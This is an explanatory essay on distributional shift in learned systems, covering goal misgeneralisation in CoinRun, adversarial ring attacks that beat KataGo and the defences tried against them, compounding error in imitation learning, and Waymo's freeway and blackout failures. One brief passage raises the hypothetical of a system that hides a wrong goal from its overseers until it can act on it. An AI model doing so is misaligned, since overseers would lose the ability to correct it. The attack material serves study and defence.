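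*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that most tests of detectors use image classifiers or static data, while an agent's inputs form a sequence that depends on its own actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) takes a more promising approach, using one detector for erratic behaviour and another for a robot that behaves consistently but makes no progress. The second detector uses a vision-language model that takes a video of the robot and a description of the task as input. The CoinRun agent's detectors lacked such a description, and neither the agent's uncertainty nor the look of the screen indicates that the task is to get a coin.

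### Predicting the goal from the training history

If detection is unreliable, it would help to predict which goal an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained 96 of these agents in two stages, usually with a different object in the second. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

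To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since these agents had seen only one object at a time.

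Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape more than colour, whereas those of Langosco and colleagues favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. So the preferred feature can change even between two maze experiments. Brown and Young also found that features rewarded in the first stage still had some influence on the agents after the second, even when the second reward was unrelated to those features. Two agents with the same final reward can therefore behave differently because they were rewarded differently earlier in training.

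Brown and Young built a model of this process that describes each agent with ten numbers. After they fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, they used only one type of network and one algorithm, with one random seed per agent, all in small mazes. To make such predictions for a different system, an engineer would first have to train and test many similar systems.

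### Whether the agent has a goal at all

"Goal" is arguably too grand a word for a network that has learned to run right and jump. The script that took no input from the screen collected nearly as many coins. The network may not even have a single goal. PPO trains an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. When they made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times, away from the place the critic rated highest.

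Shah and colleagues say a system has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there can be viewed as performing a task well. This definition makes no claims about the inside of the network. Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares how probable a path is for an agent heading towards a goal and for a "device" that follows fixed reflexes. They tried it on paths constructed in a small grid, measuring fit by negative log-probability, where lower is better. A path to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the reflex explanation. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route scored 72 under the goal explanation and 69 under the reflex explanation, slightly in favour of reflexes. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

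The word "goal" is justified to the extent that it helps predict the agent's behaviour. "Go to the wall" and "go right" gave different predictions at the permeable wall, and the experiment showed which was correct. The argument about harm requires only this predictive sense of the word, because an agent that reliably ends up in the wrong place does the same damage whether or not it represents that place internally.

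The objection is stronger against two other claims. Shah and colleagues require that a system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little retraining. If the CoinRun network does not represent the coin at all, the standard example may not meet this condition. They also describe a hypothetical system that hides a wrong goal from its overseers until it can safely act on it. Such a system would have to represent both its goal and its overseers, and an agent running past a coin is not evidence that it represents either.

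## Go programs beaten by positions they had not met

The designers of a Go program want it to win, and the rules determine who has won, so there is almost no doubt about the goal, unlike in the maze with the yellow gem. Yet some of the strongest Go programs lose to opponents that play like novices, because those opponents steer the game into positions that hardly ever came up in training.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

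### Learning from games against itself

David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it became the strongest publicly available Go program. The main outputs of its neural network are a policy, which proposes moves, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined per move.

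KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts its policy to predict the moves its search preferred, and its value estimate to predict the result of the game. Self-play supplies endless data without human help, but only from positions that arise when both players play like KataGo. The network rarely trains on positions that neither copy steers towards, even if another player could easily create them. Self-play can also leave a mistake uncorrected, because when one copy wrongly rates a group as safe, the other does too and has no reason to attack it.

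Self-play could still be expected to produce a robust player, because idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and every training game is already a contest. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

### An opponent that plays badly and wins

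The adversary started from random settings and trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not examine its internal workings.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. After KataGo's last move, its value output put its chance of winning above 99.5%, when the true figure was 1.2%. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions. But the attack depended on a computer Go scoring convention that counts stones human players would agree to remove. KataGo had trained under that convention,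 so its objective was not wrong, but a sceptic could call these wins a technicality.

Wang and colleagues therefore blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which won by capturing stones. Training it took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. On a public Go server, the same adversary ranked at about novice level.

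In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed only when it was about to lose a large group, often one move before. More search helped, but even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers took five lost games, went back to the last position from which KataGo could have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

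### Rings of stones

The adversary attacks a cyclic group, a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. It places a small group of its stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring.

Wu offers an explanation in *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer information passes only between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way to count a group's liberties in such a network is to pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding the liberties beside it. This gives the right answer on a chain with ends, but on a ring the total can go round again, so a group with five liberties may look as if it has ten or fifteen and therefore seem safe.

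When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the small group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation that the misjudgement came from a convolutional network combined with scarce data. Large rings that are in any danger probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, and in professional play they are rare enough to make the news. A counting method that fails only on them is right more than 99.9% of the time, so a more complicated method would improve results in training very little.

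People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat anyone. Others have used the same attack, also without a computer's help, against several more programs.

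For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a head start of two stones. He played sound, cautious Go, and few in the Go world had expected him to win, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that a month later the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even when they give the program nine stones. His remark suggests that the weakness remains, though he did not mention testing this against any particular version.

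One participant in the LessWrong discussion compares the attack to ordinary preparation, in which a chess player uses a computer to find a flaw in a champion's favourite opening. But he would not expect a generally weak player to be able to exploit such a flaw, whereas the adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs.

### Three defences

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a system fails and adding them to its training data. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings of stones, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

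Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design in which distant points can exchange information directly. The table gives the results of attacks with rings:

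| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions added | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| same | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| same | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
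| same | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

(The first row has 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of what KataGo's training cost.)

With less search, the program that had been through nine rounds lost 90% of its games to the same adversary. These win rates are lower bounds on how vulnerable each program is, since a better attack may exist. For example, the adversary trained against the May 2024 version also beat the December 2023 version in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the adversary built to beat the December 2023 version won 27%.

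The defences made each known attack easy to stop. After KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary in the second row, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 version, from 65%. New attacks also became harder to scale up. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the nine-round program with about 5% of that program's training compute, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had improved much faster against heavy search. However, the nine rounds weakened ordinary play somewhat, as the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one.

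The programs did not learn a general rule about rings. Later adversaries changed the size of the ring or the shape of the small group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, and an amateur can avoid all these traps almost every time by capturing the inner group first. Adversarial training also missed other kinds of weakness. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits without using rings, by exploiting a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its inputs marked the moves that the rule forbids.

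The vision transformer is the best test of Wu's explanation. It had trained for a fairly short time, which is why its adversary's share of compute looks so large. But it also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played against it and which beginners can beat, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Convolution may still worsen the problem, because *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network combining convolution with a transformer evaluated ring positions better. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play the most likely cause, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

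### A shift chosen by an opponent

Suppose a program misjudges every large ring and nothing else, and rings occur in one self-play game in a thousand. The mistake then affects 0.1% of games, too few to matter to any average. An opponent that can produce a ring in 97% of games raises the error rate to 97%. Rings are now 970 times as common as in training, so C, in the notation of the braking example, is 970, and the error rate reaches its ceiling of 970 × 0.1%. This shift depends on the program's rule, because the opponent looks for the rule's mistakes and repeats them, whereas the amount of ice in winter is the same whichever rule the car uses.

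In the same notation, the deployment loss was Σ q(x)·ℓ(x), with the shares q(x) fixed. When an opponent chooses the shift, it becomes:

loss = the maximum of Σ q(x)·ℓ(x) over every q in Q

Q contains the distributions that the opponent can bring about. In Go, Q is limited because the opponent makes only half the moves and has to get KataGo to build the ring. If the opponent could set up any position, this maximum would be the loss on the worst input. Group DRO minimises a quantity of the same form, with mixtures of the training groups as Q. The nine rounds of attack and defence also approximate this minimisation, by repeatedly finding a harmful q and reducing the loss on it.

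*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares targeted changes with random ones. In the study, an adversary removed some of the moves available to agents that had learned card games and other games by self-play. In a family of simplified poker games, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Go players cannot take away an opponent's moves in this way, but the experiment shows that testing with random changes can greatly understate the harm from targeted ones.

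The first ring attack is clearly a case of distributional shift. Rings were rare in training, the network misjudged them, and adding them to the data improved its judgement. That description fits less well after nine rounds, because 18% of the defender's training games in each round were against an adversary that built rings, so rings were no longer rare. If we called every new variety of ring another shift, almost any error on an untrained position would count as one. A more informative description is that the network had learned many kinds of ring without learning the rule that covers them all, so an opponent needed to find only one kind it had missed.

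Perfect play is an unfair standard for Go programs, because no computer can work out the best move in every position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found that agents trained in a similar way fail on rare decisive positions even in Connect Four, a game simple enough for a computer to check every move. Tseng and colleagues propose a more modest test, and every program they attacked fails it. A program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and reliably get a much better result.

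Results against ordinary opponents don't reliably reveal this kind of weakness. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran that test only once per agent.

A broader remedy is to change the opponents the program trains against. Some methods train a population of players with different strategies, so that one may find a trick like the ring and force the others to learn to counter it. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this in Go, or letting the program keep learning while its attackers learn. For a fighting game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two population methods produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. People could still beat the agents tested fairly consistently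 by defending and timing their low kicks.

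## Imitation learners that drift into unfamiliar situations

A system that learns by imitation can end up in unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes, without an opponent to lead it there as KataGo needed. In imitation learning, a computer learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats each moment of a recording as a separate example, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. If the policy steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a place where the expert never drove. The policy has had no training there, so it is likely to make a bigger mistake, a pattern researchers call compounding error.

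The loss measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. If the expert would also know how to get back on course, this loss ranks actions correctly in every situation, so the policy meets the working definition of outer-aligned. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of distributional shift as a problem of data coverage, because the environment works as before but the policy's own choices lead it into situations that the data barely cover.

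### A van that learned to steer from a human driver

ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University first presented in 1988, steered a converted Chevrolet van from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. Its first training data were 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a sharp bend confused the network when the drawn roads curved less than the test road.

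Pomerleau had the network learn from a person driving the van, which took about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he points out that the network never sees how to recover from the edge of the road because the driver keeps to the middle. A better driver would provide fewer such examples.

He made the missing examples in software. The program shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, showing the view as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each one, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. The network then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile. Neither paper compares networks trained with and without the altered images, so they do not show how much the images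 helped.

The altered images could not fill every gap in the data. A network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on the right drove well in that direction, but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on the left. It had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, a spurious feature. Shifting an image moves the ditch along with the road, so all the altered images still had the ditch on the right.

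### How one mistake can cost a whole run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a task has T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the policy errs in a fraction ε of the situations on the expert's path.

- Until its first mistake, the policy stays on the expert's path, where its error rate is ε.
- The probability that it makes any mistake along that path is therefore at most T × ε.
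- After a mistake, training says nothing about how it will behave, so the run may cost up to T.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most one run in ten contains a mistake, at a cost of up to 100, so the average is at most 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be Tε = 0.1. A held-out test would show 99.9% accuracy in both cases, because its examples also come from the expert's runs.

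The average would reach 10 only if the mistakes came at the very start, but in less extreme cases the number of mistakes also grows with the square of T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction instead. With the same T and ε, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per sequence, 47 times the linear figure.

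### DAgger

In the notation of the braking example, the deployment shares q(x) now depend on the policy. An engineer cannot collect the right data in advance, because nobody knows which situations a policy will reach until it runs. Ross and Bagnell, working with Geoffrey Gordon, therefore proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
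2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert may also take some of the actions so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach.

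To see why this helps, compare two runs. In one, the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. The runs can differ only if the policy and the expert choose different actions at step t. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert acts from then on. If ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, handing over all T steps one at a time adds at most

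u × T × ε

If an expert can correct a mistake at a total cost of 5, the bound for 100 steps is 0.5. If a single wrong action can ruin the whole run, as at the edge of a cliff, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. So DAgger restores linear growth only where the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a policy that can copy the expert in all the situations collected.

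Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly identical. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, each one lap long, the kart never fell off. Both methods used the same type of controller and the same squared-error loss, so the difference came from the situations the data covered.

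In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too, but the expert supplied the correct actions for those situations, and later policies learned to get free. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting recognition task, where the only input that depended on the program's own output was the previous letter. Character accuracy was 83.6% with cloning and 85.5% with DAgger.

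DAgger is demanding for the expert. For Mario, the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could label thousands of situations. But in a driving task, a human expert has to say how they would steer while the policy is steering, and someone has to let an unreliable policy drive.

### When logarithmic loss removes the effect of length

Researchers long took the T² result to mean that behavioural cloning does badly on long tasks. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra proved that the length of the task need not matter if training uses logarithmic loss, which at each step is the negative log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates their result.

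For simplicity, suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and training chooses among 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is identical to the expert's. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in at least 1% of runs has at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.00004, of matching all of 1,000 recorded runs. Even if the other 999 candidates were all this bad, the chance that any of them matched every recording would be at most about 4%. A policy that fits all the recordings therefore very probably follows the expert exactly in more than 99% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

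In this simple case, any loss that is zero only for a perfect copy would work. Logarithmic loss extends the argument to experts who vary their actions at random. Summed over a run, this loss equals the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training selects the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable. A loss that counted mismatches would favour a policy that always takes the expert's most common action, which may work less well.

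Let n be the number of recorded runs, N the number of candidate policies and R the most reward at stake in one run. Leaving out constants, the policy's expected loss of reward compared with the expert is at most

R × log N / n for an expert who never varies, and R × √(log N / n) for one who does.

This is consistent with T²ε, which takes the error rate per step, ε, as given. Longer recordings contain more examples, so ε falls. If 1% of runs contain one mistake, ε is 0.0001 for runs of 100 steps and 0.00001 for runs of 1,000 steps.

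The length of the task drops out only under several conditions:

- One of the candidates behaves exactly like the expert.
- The total reward at stake does not grow with length, as when a mathematics problem earns one point for the right answer. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss of reward grows linearly.
- The number of candidates does not grow with length. Learning a separate rule for each step would multiply log N by T.
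- The recordings show the behaviour the policy is meant to match, without added errors.
- The policy can match the expert's actions exactly, which in practice means choosing from a finite list.

The choice of loss can matter a great deal in imitation, but real tasks often break these conditions. A human demonstrator may see things that a robot's cameras do not, and then no policy available to the robot can match the human. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied tasks that the learner could only partly observe. The learner's errors grew strongly with task length under behavioural cloning and less under DAgger. Foster and his co-authors had found little growth in similar tasks where the learner could match the expert, which suggests that the compounding comes more from the learner's inability to match the expert than from a shortage of data.

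Sriraman and colleagues examined experts who make random errors. If 5% of the expert's actions are errors, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain none. They prove that the number of recordings needed to match the error-free expert grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows how often and how the expert errs. Noise of 5% multiplies that number by about 170 for a 100-step task and by more than 28,000 for a 200-step task. If the learner can ask the same error-prone expert about situations the learner has reached itself, the number of rounds grows at most with the square of the task's length. In experiments with language models solving mathematics problems, this interactive training did much better than cloning when the expert was noisy, and about as well when it was not.

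### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a policy's choice almost never matches the expert's exactly. Every run then contains some mismatch, and the argument about 1% of runs no longer applies. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a one-millimetre deviation that grows by 10% at each step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

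An imitator's small errors can grow even in a stable system, where disturbances die away if nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy is safe in its own system but would make small errors grow in the other, and the recordings of the experts do not contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both systems but would not copy either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the recordings well makes errors grow in at least one of the two systems.

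The result holds for every method that learns only from an expert's recordings, whatever its loss, as long as the policy it produces is smooth and any randomness in its actions is the same in every situation. Simchowitz and his co-authors also simulated a deliberately difficult system. A policy trained with squared error drifted badly, and in the long run leaving the controls alone gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

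These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show ways around them. Sufficiently varied recordings limit the growth of errors, which supports Pomerleau's decision to add images of the van off course. More complicated policies can also help, such as diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies another option, rounding actions to a finite set. This adds a rounding error, which has to stay small.

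The most common remedy in practice is action chunking, in which a robot plans several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends it together with more varied demonstrations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that chunking reduces the number of decisions. A 100-step task split into chunks of ten requires ten decisions instead of 100.

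Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, used 90 simulated tasks to test whether chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions. They let a policy choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. It did at least as well as chunking, so having fewer decisions cannot be the main reason. Chunking does reduce compounding error, but using older observations was often enough to get the same benefit.

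### Robots trained only on successful demonstrations

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they have the same gap as ALVINN's first recordings. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, measured the effect with a model called π0.5 on a simulated robot arm. They trained one version on successes only. For another, they collected that version's failures, had a motion planner work out corrections, and trained further on the corrected runs. The table shows success rates on tasks with new objects or unfamiliar clutter, with 75 attempts each:

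| Task | Successes only | With corrected failures | With corrected failures and failure guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cylinder of unfamiliar shape and colour | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes among clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit among clutter | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

In the last column, a second network trained on uncorrected failures steers the robot away from similar movements.

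Adding corrected failures to the training data raised the average success rate on these tasks from about 14% to 50%, and on five familiar tasks from 56% to 70%. The training objective was the same with and without the corrections. However, the corrections added as many as 1,000 runs to the 1,500 successful ones, and Zheng and colleagues did not test adding the same number of ordinary successes instead. Their experiment therefore lacks the kind of control that Rand provided for the cyclone model, and some of the gain may come from having more data.

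The new objects were a shift in addition to any drift that the robot caused. Training in recovery can help even if an object remains unfamiliar, because it can give the robot another chance after a failed grasp. *ReCoVLA* (2026) reports a similar gain from adding a recovery system. When the researchers replaced a toy pumpkin with a tomato and made other substitutions, the original policy succeeded in 10.0% of attempts and the version with recovery succeeded in 53.3%.

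Recordings of corrected failures need careful editing. If a robot drops a towel and then picks it up, a policy trained on the whole recording learns to copy the drop as well as the recovery. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a version of DAgger that keeps only the part after the expert steps in. The paper's own method assigns different values to the good and bad parts, and its success rate at folding a towel rose from 30% to 70% as the amount of recovery data increased fourfold.

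DAgger itself still works well on real robots. In *Recova* (2026), it raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5% across tasks that included stacking rings and packing pencils, and separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, a person had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth.

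## Robotaxis in work zones and a blackout

Pomerleau's van drove itself for up to half a mile at a time. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, now gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and in December 2025 many stopped during a power cut in San Francisco. Sun and colleagues changed one factor at a time with the weather model, but these failures happened in ordinary service, so their causes are harder to establish.

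### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The trouble with work zones began in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure, into lanes with active construction.

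Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. The company told NHTSA that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the work zone. Its update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible work zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

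The errors came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo had updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The last three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November, before the update. But Rivers and Wilkins both draw on Waymo's recall filing, which puts it a few days after the update, so the update probably failed to prevent it.

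California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and also cited a car that appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson says these incidents followed the spring's restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

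On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. The other followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed a police officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this problem on 6 November.

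Human drivers also stray into work zones, but one driver's mistake does not make the next driver much more likely to repeat it. Cars running the same software share its weaknesses, so if one car mishandles a closure, every other car that passes may do the same. Five entries on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area fit this pattern, although Waymo's filing does not give the number of separate work sites.

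### A thousand cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, and many of them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says the city heard of cars blocking emergency vehicles and he called Waymo's chief executive to have them removed.

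The cars had a rule to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it moved. The staff advise the car on the safest action but do not steer it, and it then normally proceeds. During the blackout so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

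Waymo's account of the blackout does not give the number of requests or of staff on duty, but invented figures can show how such a backlog grows. Suppose ten people answer requests from 1,000 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can give 1,200 answers an hour. A car drives for two hours between requests on an ordinary day, but for only ten minutes in the blackout.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
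|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour if every answer came at once | about 500 | about 5,700 |
| Answers the staff can give per hour | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Average time a car stands still per request | about 30 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Cars standing still at any moment | about 4 | 800 |

Cars wait an average of 40 minutes because the staff can give only 1,200 answers an hour. With 1,000 cars, each gets an answer every 50 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other 40, so four fifths of the fleet is stationary at any moment.

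On an ordinary day, these ten people would seem ample. If the cars run into problems independently, the number of requests per hour rarely differs much from 500, and even an exceptional hour with 600 would use only half the staff's capacity. With a larger fleet, demand varies even less relative to its average, which encourages a company to keep less spare capacity. But this calculation assumes that the cars need help at different times. A blackout, earthquake or flood affects them all at once, and because they run the same software, they tend to need help in the same situations.

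The ceiling of C times the training loss in the braking example assumes that the loss on an input does not depend on how common the input is. The blackout also breaks this assumption. In the invented fleet, moments of doubt become 12 times as frequent per hour of driving. Cars ordinarily spend 0.4% of their time waiting for answers, so a twelvefold rise would bring this to about 5% if each wait stayed the same length. It reaches 80% because the wait grows from 30 seconds when few cars are in doubt to 40 minutes when all of them are. Testing a single car at a dark signal would not reveal this problem.

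Experts who spoke to Axios before Waymo gave its fuller account suspected instead that the outage had disrupted the cellular network and cut the cars off from the remote staff. Waymo's account does not mention the network. Both explanations may be correct, and extra staff would not help a car that cannot reach them. In either case, the blackout made the cars need help and also made help harder to get, whereas formal guarantees for systems that ask for help usually assume that someone answers in time.

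Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests for human help, but it also removes some human checks during an unusual event. A car waiting for an answer also needs a safe fallback, such as pulling over clear of the intersection. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, suggested that the company hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Drills involving many cars at once could expose a shortage of human help.

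Requests for help are even less useful when the car does not recognise a work zone, because it has no reason to ask. The CoinRun agent had the same problem when it ran past the coin without asking the expert. Waymo's June update let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a freeway work zone, but that help comes only after the car is already among the workers.

### How a good average can hide a dangerous fault

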